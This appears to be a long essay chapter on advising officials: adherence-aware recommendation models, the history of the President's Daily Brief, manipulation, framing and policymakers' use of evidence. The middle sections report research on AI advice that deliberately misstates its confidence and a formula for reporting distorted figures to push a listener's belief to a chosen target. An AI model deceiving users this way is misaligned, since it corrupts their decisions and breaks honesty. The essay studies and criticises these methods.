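An adviser who relies on stated goals still needs some psychology, but only about people in general. He has to know that people give different answers when they choose between two options than when they adjust one to match the other. He can then ask the minister in both ways, show her where her answers conflict, and let her settle it. All of this can go into a written procedure before he meets her, and she, her opponents and an auditor can read it. He doesn't need to know how the newspapers treated her two years ago. He might still be tempted to find out, because a minister whose values are half-formed is easier both to help and to lead than one who has made up her mind.

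## Advice that is only partly followed

Unlike the minister in the previous section, many decision-makers neither give advice their full attention nor act on their conclusions. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24 per cent of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.77 per cent. The World Health Organization notes that patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50 per cent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) cite both figures in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* and argue that advisers should account for partial adherence. The plan that would be best if followed fully may be the wrong one to recommend to someone who will follow only part of it.

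### Planning for partial compliance

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who faces a series of decisions, each of which brings some benefit and also changes the situation she faces next. A policy, in their sense, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Her baseline policy is what she does without advice. The adviser recommends another policy, and in each situation she follows it with probability θ, her adherence level. (The previous section used θ for the state of the levee.) What she ends up doing is the effective policy:

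effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

Designers of recommendation software normally assume that θ is 1 and look for the policy that would do best if she always followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the recommendation that leads to the best effective policy.

They illustrate the difference with an abstract example with five states and two decisions. Applied to flooding, the minister decides in the first year whether to keep the old levee or start digging a floodway, a channel that carries high water around the town. Starting the floodway brings a small benefit of 0.1 after one year, say from work for local firms. Her second decision is whether to continue with her chosen project or abandon it. If she finishes the floodway, or maintains the levee, the town is safe and gains 1 in every later year. If she abandons the project, the town gains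 nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so each year's benefit counts half as much as the previous year's.

The minister usually keeps the levee and maintains it, which returns 0.5. She also tends to freeze large projects halfway, but this does no harm as long as she never starts one. The ideal plan is to dig the floodway and finish it, which returns 0.55. The plan also includes an instruction to stop maintaining the levee if she kept it, since the floodway should have replaced it by then. This instruction does not lower the plan's calculated return, because nobody who follows the whole plan reaches it.

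Now suppose she follows the plan half the time. Four histories are equally likely.

| First decision | Second decision | Return, original plan | Return, repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | Follows the plan | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Follows the plan | Reverts to habit | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reverts to habit | Follows the plan | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverts to habit | Reverts to habit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.275 | 0.4 |

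The original plan returns 0.275 on average, little more than half of what she would have achieved with no adviser. Some of this loss comes from the careless instruction about the levee. Replacing it with an instruction to maintain the levee if she has kept it raises the average to 0.4, but she would still have done better without advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a break-even point for each version. The original plan returns 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95), so it beats her usual practice only if she follows it more than 95 per cent of the time. For the repaired plan, the break-even point is 90 per cent. By the time of the second decision, a levee that she will certainly maintain is worth 1. A floodway that she has started is worth 0.1 + θ, because she finishes it with probability θ and otherwise gets nothing more. The adviser should therefore recommend the floodway only if θ is greater than 0.9.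 If she follows advice 60 per cent of the time, he should recommend the levee, even though he knows the floodway is better.

The same method works for larger problems. The adviser replaces the consequences of each recommendation with a mixture of what happens if the decision-maker follows it and what happens if she doesn't, then solves an ordinary planning problem.

### How much harm a good plan can do

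Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the damage has no limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount *M*, some decision problem exists in which the ideal plan, followed at that level, does worse than usual practice by at least *M*. Their proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. At a discount factor of 0.99, usual practice returns about 98, while the original plan, followed half the time, returns about 49. The minister would have to follow the plan more than 99.9 per cent of the time to match usual practice.

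But the shortfall grows only as fast as the stakes, and in this example half-compliance with the original plan never loses more than half of what usual practice would have achieved. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also simulate a more ordinary problem, deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. Here the loss from ignoring adherence depends heavily on how badly the operator behaves when not following the advice. If the operator's habit is never to repair the machine, an adviser who ignores adherence loses up to 13.34 per cent of the achievable return, but loses nothing once adherence reaches 0.88. If the operator at least repairs the machine after it breaks down, the loss is at most about 0.5 per cent for adherence above 0.35, and reaches 4.01 per cent below that.

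Whether partial adherence should change the advice also depends on whether one decision sets up the next. If each decision stands alone, partial adherence reduces the benefit of good advice but does not change what the adviser should recommend. An evacuation order for tonight is close to this case. If the chance of failure is 35 per cent and the minister's threshold is 20 per cent, "evacuate" is the right recommendation whether she signs such orders always or one time in ten. Partial adherence is dangerous when a reform's early steps are harmful without the later ones. A health ministry that closes hospital wards in the first year and plans to pay for home care in the second faces the same problem as the minister with the half-dug channel.

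### One number, and what else?

The method suits anyone who wants to keep advisers away from psychology, because it doesn't use the minister's reasons for refusing advice. She may distrust the software, know something it doesn't, or fear bad press, and the formula treats all of these as chance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that the adviser needs to know little about the pattern of her refusals. Suppose he knows only that her probability of following his advice never falls below θ, and he fears that she will refuse whenever refusal does most damage. The recommendation that is best when she follows advice with a constant probability of θ also gives him the best guarantee against that worst case.

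The adviser needs to know the baseline policy as well as θ, and the floodway example depends on a part of that policy that no record contains. The minister has never started a floodway, so nobody has seen what she does with a half-finished one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest a medical parallel, a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The adviser has to guess how she will behave in a situation that only his own advice would create. He could look at what she did with a half-built bridge, ask her, or assume the worst. Somebody who understood why she freezes projects might guess better than he could by any of these methods, and this seems to me the best argument for a psychological model in the work on adherence. The argument applies to new situations, for which there are no records, and it is weaker wherever the adviser can simply ask.

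Two ministers with the same average adherence can need different advice. Imagine a different minister who accepts half of all plans but always finishes those she accepts. Her adherence level is also 0.5, but she never leaves a channel half dug, so the ideal plan gives her 0.55 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.525. The adviser should recommend the floodway to her and the levee to the minister who changes her mind midway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open how far their results extend to random adherence that persists over time. An adviser can still tell the two ministers apart without modelling their psychology, by checking whether they refuse at the start of projects or in the middle.

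The reasons for a refusal also matter because the refusal may be right. The minister might know of a cheap natural channel that the adviser has missed, so that leaving the floodway unfinished, or dropping the levee, leads to a benefit of 2 a year instead of nothing. With the example's other numbers unchanged, half-compliance then returns 0.775, which is better than either her usual practice or the adviser's plan. Kesavan and Kushwaha likewise found that the merchants' overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales but lowered it for products in decline.

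In 2022, Sun and colleagues studied workers in Alibaba's warehouses, who sometimes packed orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended because it ignored that some goods fold or compress. Others chose larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. Sun and colleagues identified the orders for which workers had more than a 50 per cent chance of overruling the software, and changed the recommended box for those orders. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this reduced non-adherence by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. The method required knowing that some goods fold and making a prediction for each order, which is more detailed than a single adherence level, but it did not require a theory of the packers' minds.

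### Learning how someone takes advice

An adviser who does not know θ can estimate it by counting how often the decision-maker follows recommendations. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) have the adviser do this while still giving advice. The minister has followed six of ten recommendations, so the estimate is 0.6. It rises to 7/11, or about 0.64, if she follows the next one. When a recommendation matches what she would have done anyway, the adviser cannot tell whether she followed it. The adviser therefore needs to know her usual practice, which Faros and colleagues assume is fixed and already learned by watching her.

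A minister who followed six of ten recommendations might have a true adherence level anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best recommendation changes only at certain adherence thresholds. With the repaired floodway plan, the only threshold is 0.9, so even this rough estimate is enough to favour the levee.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows adherence to vary with the situation and the action recommended. A minister might follow nine in ten recommendations to send buses, but only five in ten to order an evacuation. The adviser can also stay silent, in which case the minister follows her usual practice. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty, β, because constant advice is annoying. The adviser then speaks only when speaking now, and advising as well as possible afterwards, would gain at least β over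 staying silent to the end. Raising β step by step shows which moments matter most. Advice has little benefit if the minister almost never follows it, and none if she is already deciding well without it.

Chen and colleagues' learning method starts by assuming that the person follows all advice, plans on that basis, and lowers its estimates when she refuses. This works in a computer game, which can easily be replayed, but a ministry has fewer rounds to learn from. For a reform with four decisions, ten possible situations and three possible actions, their guarantee allows about 30,000 reforms, leaving out constants and logarithms, in which the advice falls short of the best possible by more than a tenth of the maximum score. This is a worst-case bound and the number may be much lower in practice, but no minister will supply data on that scale. Assuming full compliance at the start is also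 risky when a decision can be made only once, as with digging a floodway.

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, try to do without prior data. Their assistant starts with a range of guesses about how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what she does when she rejects one. At each step it draws several possible users from that range, works out the best plan for each and makes a suggestion based on all of them. It then gives more weight to the guesses that fit what she does.

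Dieckow and Murena tested their assistant with simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid. When users accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, the assistant did much better than one that recommended the ideal route, and about as well as one that knew the user's characteristics from the start. When users accepted less often over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments. Errors hurt performance most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept, as Chen and colleagues' method does at first. Dieckow and Murena describe the grid as a toy environment, and they have not yet tested the assistant with people.

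The simulated users were attracted to some landmarks and repelled by others. To predict where a user will go when she ignores a suggestion, an assistant needs something close to a map of what she likes and avoids. Dieckow and Murena estimate her behaviour directly, without trying to separate her goals from her errors, so they avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Even so, their method shows how a behavioural model expands from a count of refusals to include what would drive a person away, once the adviser has to predict her behaviour in places she has not yet been.

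Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that more adherence is never worse, provided the adviser adjusts his recommendation to it, and conclude that it is always worth trying to increase compliance. Simpler plans and clearer explanations are harmless ways to do so. But an adviser who is rewarded when people approve of his advice can increase compliance more easily by recommending what they already like. He can also change the facts he reports.

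### Changing the numbers

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether an AI system that misstates its confidence could help people make better judgements. They recruited 49 to 79 members of the public for each of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit post, or a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and how sure they were on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, as the participants knew, and its stated confidence was roughly accurate.

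Honest advice helped in all four tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after honest advice | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 35% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 48% |

However, people often didn't change their answers, and on all four tasks they remained less accurate than the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the nearly 8,000 responses to build a behavioural model from two small neural networks. One predicts whether a person will change her answer, and the other by how much. Both use her first answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and sex. The researchers then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would, according to the model, make people's final answers most accurate. The distortion could change how sure the AI appeared, but not which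 answer it favoured. Making the AI look more confident than it was improved people's final judgements, first in simulations and then in experiments on all four tasks.

Their formula converts the honest confidence into log-odds, stretches it, adds a constant and converts it back. With a constant of 1 and no stretching, a setting they use to explain the formula, the AI never appears less than 73 per cent confident, and an honest 60 per cent becomes 80. That may help someone who only has to pick the likelier of two answers, as in the question about cities, but it can ruin a decision in which one error is much worse than the other. If the levee has a 35 per cent chance of failing, the favoured answer is that it will hold, and the same setting inflates the AI's confidence in that answer, so the displayed chance of failure falls to about 17 per cent. That is below the minister's threshold of 20,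 so she leaves the town where it is.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead its users, and they say the method is not suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that designers should study how people use advice. Others treat miscalibration as a hazard. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) starts from the view that accurate confidence helps people judge how far to trust an AI. It examines how inaccurate confidence affects trust and reliance, and how well people can detect the inaccuracy.

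In the experiments the distortion at least served the participants' own aim of answering correctly. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse an adviser whose aim may be different. He wants the person's final estimate to land on a target, which may be the truth or may be whatever suits his institution. The person combines his figure with her own prior belief and sometimes with the answer of a personal AI such as ChatGPT, which the adviser can predict by asking it the same question. If she consults both, her estimate is

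*D* = (*m* + *as* + *bg*) / (1 + *a* + *b*),

where *m* is her prior belief, *s* is the adviser's figure, *g* is the chatbot's, and *a* and *b* are the weights she gives them relative to her own belief. To bring her to the target *r*, the adviser should report

*s* = *r* + (*r* − *m*)/*a* + *k*(*r* − *g*).

The second term cancels her prior belief, and the third offsets the chatbot's influence. The factor *k* is 0 if she never consults the chatbot and rises to *b*/*a* if she always does.

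The minister believed at noon that the levee had a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the true chance is now 35 per cent. If she gives the adviser's figure the same weight as her own belief, he has to say 65 per cent to bring her to 35. If she also always consults a chatbot and gives its answer equal weight, and it says 20 per cent, he has to say 80. The minister who moved only a third of the way towards a new figure would have to hear 95 per cent, even without a chatbot.

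The adviser does worst when he cannot tell whether she will consult the chatbot. If there is an even chance that she will, his best figure is about 70 per cent, which leaves her at 37 per cent if she doesn't consult it and 32 per cent if she does. With these weights, his expected error is greatest when she consults it 60 per cent of the time. The error is zero if she never or always consults it, because he can then choose a figure that exactly offsets the other influences on her.

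Liu and Sinchaisri's paper is pure theory. It assumes that the adviser knows the minister's prior belief, how much weight she gives each source and how often she consults the chatbot, but nothing about her fears or vanity. This behavioural model is enough for him to make her believe any number he chooses, and the formula is the same whether that number is true or a convenient lie.

The model also assumes that the minister never notices the exaggeration and treats his inflated report as an honest but imperfect reading of the levee. A real minister who heard 95 per cent several times and saw the levee hold on most of those nights would start to discount what he said, and he would need to exaggerate even more. If he gave the same figure to the hospital and the mayor, it would mislead them too. Liu and Sinchaisri consider an adviser who cannot distort his recommendation, for legal or ethical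 reasons or because he fears for his reputation. He instead spends resources on earning more trust, for instance by explaining his methods or obtaining certification. This is better than exaggerating, although they also include branding among the ways to gain trust.

### Changing the plan and leaving the figures alone

An adviser can let the minister's adherence level affect which plan he recommends and still report the probabilities and costs accurately. In the floodway case, he would tell her that a finished floodway is worth 0.55 and the levee 0.5. He would add that her department tends to abandon half of such projects midway, so a floodway she starts is worth only 0.3 on average, and that he therefore recommends the levee.

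He should tell her all of this, not only the last part. If he quietly recommends the levee, she may believe that it is the best option, and a minister who would have finished the floodway loses the chance to say so. Telling her also lets them use the same fact about her behaviour to look for a better plan. She might ask parliament to commit the money for both years in a single vote, so that nobody can stop the work halfway and leave the floodway in its dangerous half-finished state. If she accepts that proposal half the time and otherwise keeps the levee, the average return is 0.525, which is better than recommending the levee.

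The evacuation is a harder case for honesty. Tonight there is no second year to rearrange. If the minister hears 35 per cent and moves only a third of the way from 5, she will stop at 15, below her threshold of 20, and will not order the evacuation. A false 95 per cent would persuade her to order it and spare her an expected loss of 15 by her own values, so lying has some justification. But the adviser has honest options that Liu and Sinchaisri's model leaves out, since it only lets him send a number. He can explain how the river has changed since noon. He can remind her that she set the threshold herself and that the agency's figure is well above it. He can also prepare for a refusal by moving the hospital patients before dusk.

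These methods may fail, and then the honest adviser will have done worse that night than the liar. But he can show the minister exactly how he used what he knows about her. She can check his count of abandoned projects, dispute it, or prove it wrong by finishing the next one. The adviser who says 95 per cent cannot explain his reasoning to her, because once she knows he means 35, she will read it as 35 and stop at 15 again.

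## How officials use advice

Researchers who build formal models can assume what a minister believes and how often she follows advice, but advisers in government have to find out. The President's Daily Brief, the secret summary of world events that American intelligence officers write for the president, provides an unusually long record of advisers adapting to one reader after another. In *Getting to Know the President*, Helgerson (2012) tells its history using CIA files and interviews with briefers and four former presidents. He led the team that briefed Bill Clinton after the 1992 election.

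### Fitting the brief to its reader

When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the CIA's daily bulletin reached him in a large package of other papers, and he often left it unread. Helgerson writes that Kennedy was therefore less well informed than he thought, and that he had no reply ready when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev blustered at him in Vienna that June. The failed invasion of Cuba in April had already damaged Kennedy's trust in the agency. His military aide, General Chester Clifton, warned the CIA that it would have to present its information in an entirely different way.

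A few CIA officers then designed the President's Intelligence Checklist with Clifton, without telling their superiors. The first issue had seven small pages, with 14 items of two sentences each, some longer notes and a few maps. The officers left out the usual source classifications and wrote in everyday language. Kennedy was soon reading it regularly and giving instructions based on it.

Lyndon Johnson stopped reading the Checklist within weeks of succeeding Kennedy. In December 1964 the CIA replaced it with the President's Daily Brief. Johnson did much of his reading in bed at night, so the agency delivered the new paper in the late afternoon. When he changed his mind, the agency moved delivery to 6:30 in the morning.

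The adjustments continued under later presidents. Helgerson, in the fourth edition of *Getting to Know the President*, reports that George W. Bush read a little and then learned best by questioning his briefer. Barack Obama read on a tablet computer, typically four articles of up to two pages each and two pages of updates on the Middle East. Donald Trump preferred print, and his version usually had three one-page items and some brief updates. When asked how closely Trump read it, his first briefer, Ted Gistaro, replied, "He touched it. He doesn't really read anything." Trump instead listened to briefings two or three times a week, with maps and satellite images in front of him. This seems to have worked at least some of the time, since in his first session as president he recounted the main points of an earlier item on Afghanistan and asked for his policy staff to take account of it. James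 Clapper, who directed national intelligence until January 2017, was less impressed and recalled "eight or nine minutes of real intelligence in an hour's discussion".

To make these changes, the briefers needed a coarse model of each president's behaviour, covering when he read, for how long and in what form. They got much of this from aides who passed on the president's reactions, and they could have got more by asking him. Jimmy Carter suggested to Helgerson that the CIA give each president-elect a paper describing how his predecessors had received intelligence and let him choose.

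A change of format can still affect the substance. When Trump's briefers shortened the book, they moved material it might once have contained into notes that the briefer could use if the conversation turned to it. A shorter message, like the flood alarm with only two settings, leaves the adviser to decide more of what the official is told.

One change, giving the publication a new name and look, may also have catered to a grievance. While Johnson was vice president, Kennedy's staff had ordered that he must never see the Checklist. Bromley Smith, the aide who had given that order and who stayed on under Johnson, thought the new president was probably disinclined to read a paper tailored to Kennedy and denied to himself. The CIA also wanted a new publication so that it could drop some of the Checklist's other readers without offending them. Removing an irritant so that Johnson would look at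 the same facts seems harmless, and nobody would have needed to hide it from him.

Knowing about a grievance did not always help. Richard Nixon believed that the CIA had cost him the 1960 election, and the agency knew it. After he won in 1968, it set up an office in New York and sent him a sealed envelope of intelligence every day. His secretary stockpiled the envelopes unopened, and he read none of them for the first month. The CIA redesigned the brief again, this time to suit Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who decided what Nixon would see. Helgerson doubts that the agency could have managed the relationship any better.

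His history shows which formats the presidents read, but not which ones led to better decisions, because he declines on principle to judge how well they used the intelligence they received.

### Writing the president's name into the paper

According to Political Wire's *How to Brief Trump* (2017), Reuters reported in May 2017 that officials at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House, put Trump's name into "as many paragraphs as we can because he keeps reading if he's mentioned". Talking Points Memo carried the same story. The evidence is thin because Reuters relied on one unnamed source, who was relaying what council officials had told him. The report also concerns the council's own papers, not the Daily Brief, and Helgerson describes nothing like it in his chapter on Trump.

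If the story is true, the officials used Trump's name to hold his attention, which worked only because he likes to read about himself. Unlike a map, which helps a reader understand where an army is, his name gave him no information about the army. Assuming that nobody told him about the practice, it counts as manipulation on the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness. Noggle's test is harder to apply. The officials drew the president's attention towards national security, where it belonged, so in one respect they brought him closer to the ideal. But putting his name into a paragraph about events in which he played no part could also give him a false idea of how far those events depended on him.

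The officials needed only a behavioural model of Trump, "he keeps reading if he's mentioned", not a theory of his vanity. Their model of Johnson, "he reads in bed", was of the same kind. They could have told Johnson why his brief arrived in the afternoon, and he would presumably have been pleased. It is harder to imagine them telling Trump why his name was in every paragraph. Beginning each item with the decision he had to make would also have given him a reason to read on, and they could have done that openly.

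Advisers can hold a president's attention without determining what he believes. On 6 January 2017 the heads of the intelligence agencies showed Trump their evidence that Russia had interfered in the election he had just won. Clapper told Helgerson that nobody on Trump's team disputed the findings, and the evidence led Trump to acknowledge in public that Russia was probably behind the hacking. But he and his team also drew a conclusion that suited him, claiming that the agencies had found no effect on the result. The agencies had expressly declined to judge that question.

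### How close an adviser should stand

Intelligence officers have argued about their relations with policymakers since the CIA's early years. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became a founder of CIA analysis, set out the classic position in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He argued that analysts need enough guidance from policymakers to know which questions matter, but must stay far enough away to keep their judgement independent. An analyst who knows which policy the minister favours, and wants her to succeed, may start to find evidence for it.

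The political scientist Willmoore Kendall reviewed the book that year and complained that Kent's analysts were too remote from the elected politicians who had to shape events. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and later led the agency, also pressed for closer contact. He thought analysts could not give policymakers relevant or timely intelligence unless they knew what policymakers were trying to achieve, who made the decisions, and how.

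Johnson's first CIA director, John McCone, shows the risk that worried Kent. Helgerson recounts that the new president asked McCone for policy ideas as well as intelligence, particularly on Vietnam, where McCone was gloomier than Johnson's other advisers. This flattered McCone, and in March 1964 he proposed a six-point programme that would have escalated the war well beyond anything Johnson was considering. Johnson refused, sided with his defence secretary, and by the end of the month had lost interest in McCone's intelligence updates too. Once McCone had taken a side in a policy dispute, he found it harder to get Johnson to listen to his facts. However, the CIA's pessimism about Vietnam would probably have annoyed Johnson even if McCone had never recommended anything.

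Richard Helms, who became CIA director in 1966, stuck to the facts and left policy to others. He still got close enough to President Johnson to be useful, by attending his Tuesday lunches and sending him short papers on whatever he was dealing with. Just before Nixon's inauguration, Kissinger told Helms to brief the National Security Council and leave before it discussed policy. Helms thought this ridiculous, because people debating a policy keep needing to check facts. Nixon happened to invite everyone at the first meeting to stay for lunch, so Helms stayed, and he kept staying at later meetings. His restraint did not win over Nixon, who continued to complain about the agency's estimates.

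An adviser close to the president mostly learns about the decision: what the president wants, which options he is weighing and when he must choose. Kendall and Gates could make their case without asking analysts to study his fears. An adviser who knows the president's aims is more tempted to please him, but that temptation comes from wanting to keep access or win an argument. A psychological model only makes the temptation easier to act on.

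At the other extreme, a briefing takes no account of who receives it. The rules for briefing candidates in the 2016 election came close to this. Helgerson explains that either candidate could ask for an extra subject, but the intelligence agencies would then tell the rival and offer the same briefing. Hillary Clinton and Trump therefore heard about the same subjects, although she had been secretary of state for four years and he had never held public office. The briefers felt that the session was more of a formality for her. The rules wasted some time, but they let the agencies show that they had favoured neither side.

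### Arguing in front of the leader

The political scientist Alexander George proposed dealing with a leader's biases through the design of meetings. In "The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy" (1972), he argued that a president should hear advisers make competing cases for different options before deciding. A custodian, normally the national security adviser, runs the debate without arguing for any option. He checks that the weaker side has enough staff and information, brings in people to argue for a neglected option, and has someone test shared assumptions. George thought this would work only if no advocate greatly outmatched the others, the president took part, and there was enough time for debate.

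Suppose the flood minister hears one official argue for evacuating the town, another for waiting, and a third for moving only the hospital patients. If she dreads being mocked in the newspapers again, she may want to pass quickly over the case for evacuating, but the first official will make it anyway. None of the three needs to know about that fear. Hearing all three arguments would also protect her from other biases that nobody has noticed.

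Helgerson describes an accidental example. On 21 December 1968, a team from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) briefed Kissinger on the balance of nuclear forces, using only the highest estimates of Soviet strength. CIA experts at the briefing questioned some of the conclusions. Kissinger and the future attorney general, John Mitchell, then asked increasingly probing questions, which dismayed the briefers, and both men said afterwards that they were dissatisfied. Helgerson counts the briefing as a failure. By George's standard it was a partial success, because Kissinger learned that the figures were disputed before Nixon had to rely on them.

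Kissinger was a poor custodian. He alone briefed Nixon on intelligence during the transition, and he stopped the CIA from sending Nixon its national estimates, arguing that no single department should present its views directly to the president-elect. A CIA officer pointed out that the estimates represented the views of all the intelligence agencies, but Kissinger didn't change his mind.

Multiple advocacy is slow, so it suits a two-year floodway project better than an evacuation order due by 6 p.m. It also fails if all the advocates share the same mistaken belief, and it requires a leader who can bear to listen to an argument. At a meeting on Vietnam two days after Kennedy's death, Johnson said that he wanted "no more divisions of opinion", but in private he kept asking McCone for a view that differed from everyone else's. In his later work, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*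 (1980), George accepts that advisers must fit the system to how the president takes in information and how much conflict he tolerates. That requires some knowledge of the president, but he can supply most of it himself, and his staff use it to arrange the debate, not to decide who wins.

### What happens when officials see evidence

These histories cannot show what a president would have done with different advice. Experiments can better show how advice changes decisions, though usually those of less powerful people. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe the most ambitious one in *How Research Affects Policy*. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, and their sample included 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of these mayors to invite to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes.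 A local presenter described the letters, reported trials in which they had increased payment, and handed out a short written summary.

Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 31.7 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Because only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors had come to the talk, Hjort and colleagues compared all those invited with all those not invited, and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of attending. Attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about zero to 21 points.

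Every mayor at the talk got the same evidence, so if the effect is real, it did not depend on tailoring the evidence to each mayor. The researchers did draw on some knowledge of mayors in general, choosing tax reminder letters partly because mayors in their focus groups had said they wanted more revenue. But they did not ask which mayors were vain or anxious, and mayors who could not run for re-election adopted the letters about as readily as the rest. The researchers also found no clear differences by other traits, such as age and party, although the sample was too small to rule them out.

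The experiment does not prove that the trial results persuaded anyone. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, or a bare recommendation from a trusted organisation might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues point out that a third of municipalities already used reminders, and that the talk made beliefs about the size of the effect more accurate, even among tax officials back home. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, so mayors who adopt them on good evidence may still not act on equally good evidence for a decision such as closing a hospital.

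In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues studied how evidence changes beliefs by asking 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official could then offer lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in return for the result of a real trial. On average they offered tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, they moved roughly a third of the way from their own estimate towards it, though about a quarter did not move at all. The researchers did not measure how sure the officials were of their first estimates, so the experiment does not show whether those who did not move were stubborn.

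A better test is whether they gave more weight to larger studies. Let π be the weight that an official puts on a study and 1 − π the weight on her earlier belief. If *V* is the variance of her earlier belief and *s*²/*n* is the variance of a study of *n* people, then Bayes' rule, with normal distributions, gives

π/(1 − π) = *nV*/*s*².

The ratio on the left should therefore rise in proportion to the size of the study. A trial in Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one in Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. One American trial was 37.9 times as large as another, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high. The officials took sample size into account but, if the studies were otherwise equally reliable, gave it too little weight.

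An adviser can correct this mistake without finding out who makes it, by combining the studies himself, giving each the right weight, and reporting one estimate with its margin of error. Officials may still misread the margin. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), by the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at development bank workshops. The policymakers responded too little to the width of confidence intervals, as Hjort and colleagues note, and gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news. The Brazilian officials showed no such optimism on average, and did not tend to favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

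In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues report survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians read simple tables of figures and said which of two service providers did better. Some tables gave the providers neutral labels, while others identified them as public and private, a politically disputed distinction. With the public and private labels, politicians tended to misread figures that went against their views. The researchers expected more evidence to overcome this, but prior attitudes had more influence when politicians were given more evidence.

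The subject probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Political parties disagree about whether private firms should run public services, and a politician may have campaigned on the issue, whereas few people have built a career on the effect of preschool on test scores. If the subject does explain it, an adviser who knows which subjects are politically contested can predict where plain evidence will fail, and he can learn a minister's position from her speeches.

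The experiment also suggests a remedy that does not depend on the minister's position. The adviser could show every minister the results for "provider A" and "provider B", ask which is better, and only then reveal which is private. A minister would then have read the table correctly before learning which provider was private, though she might still change her mind afterwards, and might have good reasons to, since satisfaction ratings are not all that matters about a public service.

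### Framing and decision aids

Officials can also reach different decisions when an adviser describes the same facts in different words. The standard demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

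| Description | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose the certain outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two rows offer the same choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. Some critics reply that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the certain outcome sounds better in the first row and choosing it is not a mistake.

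Experience in office does not seem to protect people from such effects. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues used decision tasks to compare serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens. Framing strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks. They were also more inclined than citizens to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to stick with a policy when it was described as the status quo.

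An adviser who wanted the certain programme could exploit this by speaking of lives saved, without knowing anything about the particular minister. An honest adviser does not need to know her either. He can write that 200 people will live and 400 will die, which gives both frames and removes the ambiguity that the critics point to. For an old project, he can leave out the money already spent and compare only future costs and benefits. These habits might not remove a bias completely, but he can use them with every minister.

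The economist Mattie Toma and the public administration scholar Elizabeth Bell tested standard aids of this kind in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024). They asked participants, including policymakers in US federal agencies, to judge the value of programmes that differed in impact. Without the aids, a 1 per cent increase in a programme's impact raised the value the policymakers put on it by only about 0.33 per cent, so they valued a programme with twice the impact only about a quarter more.

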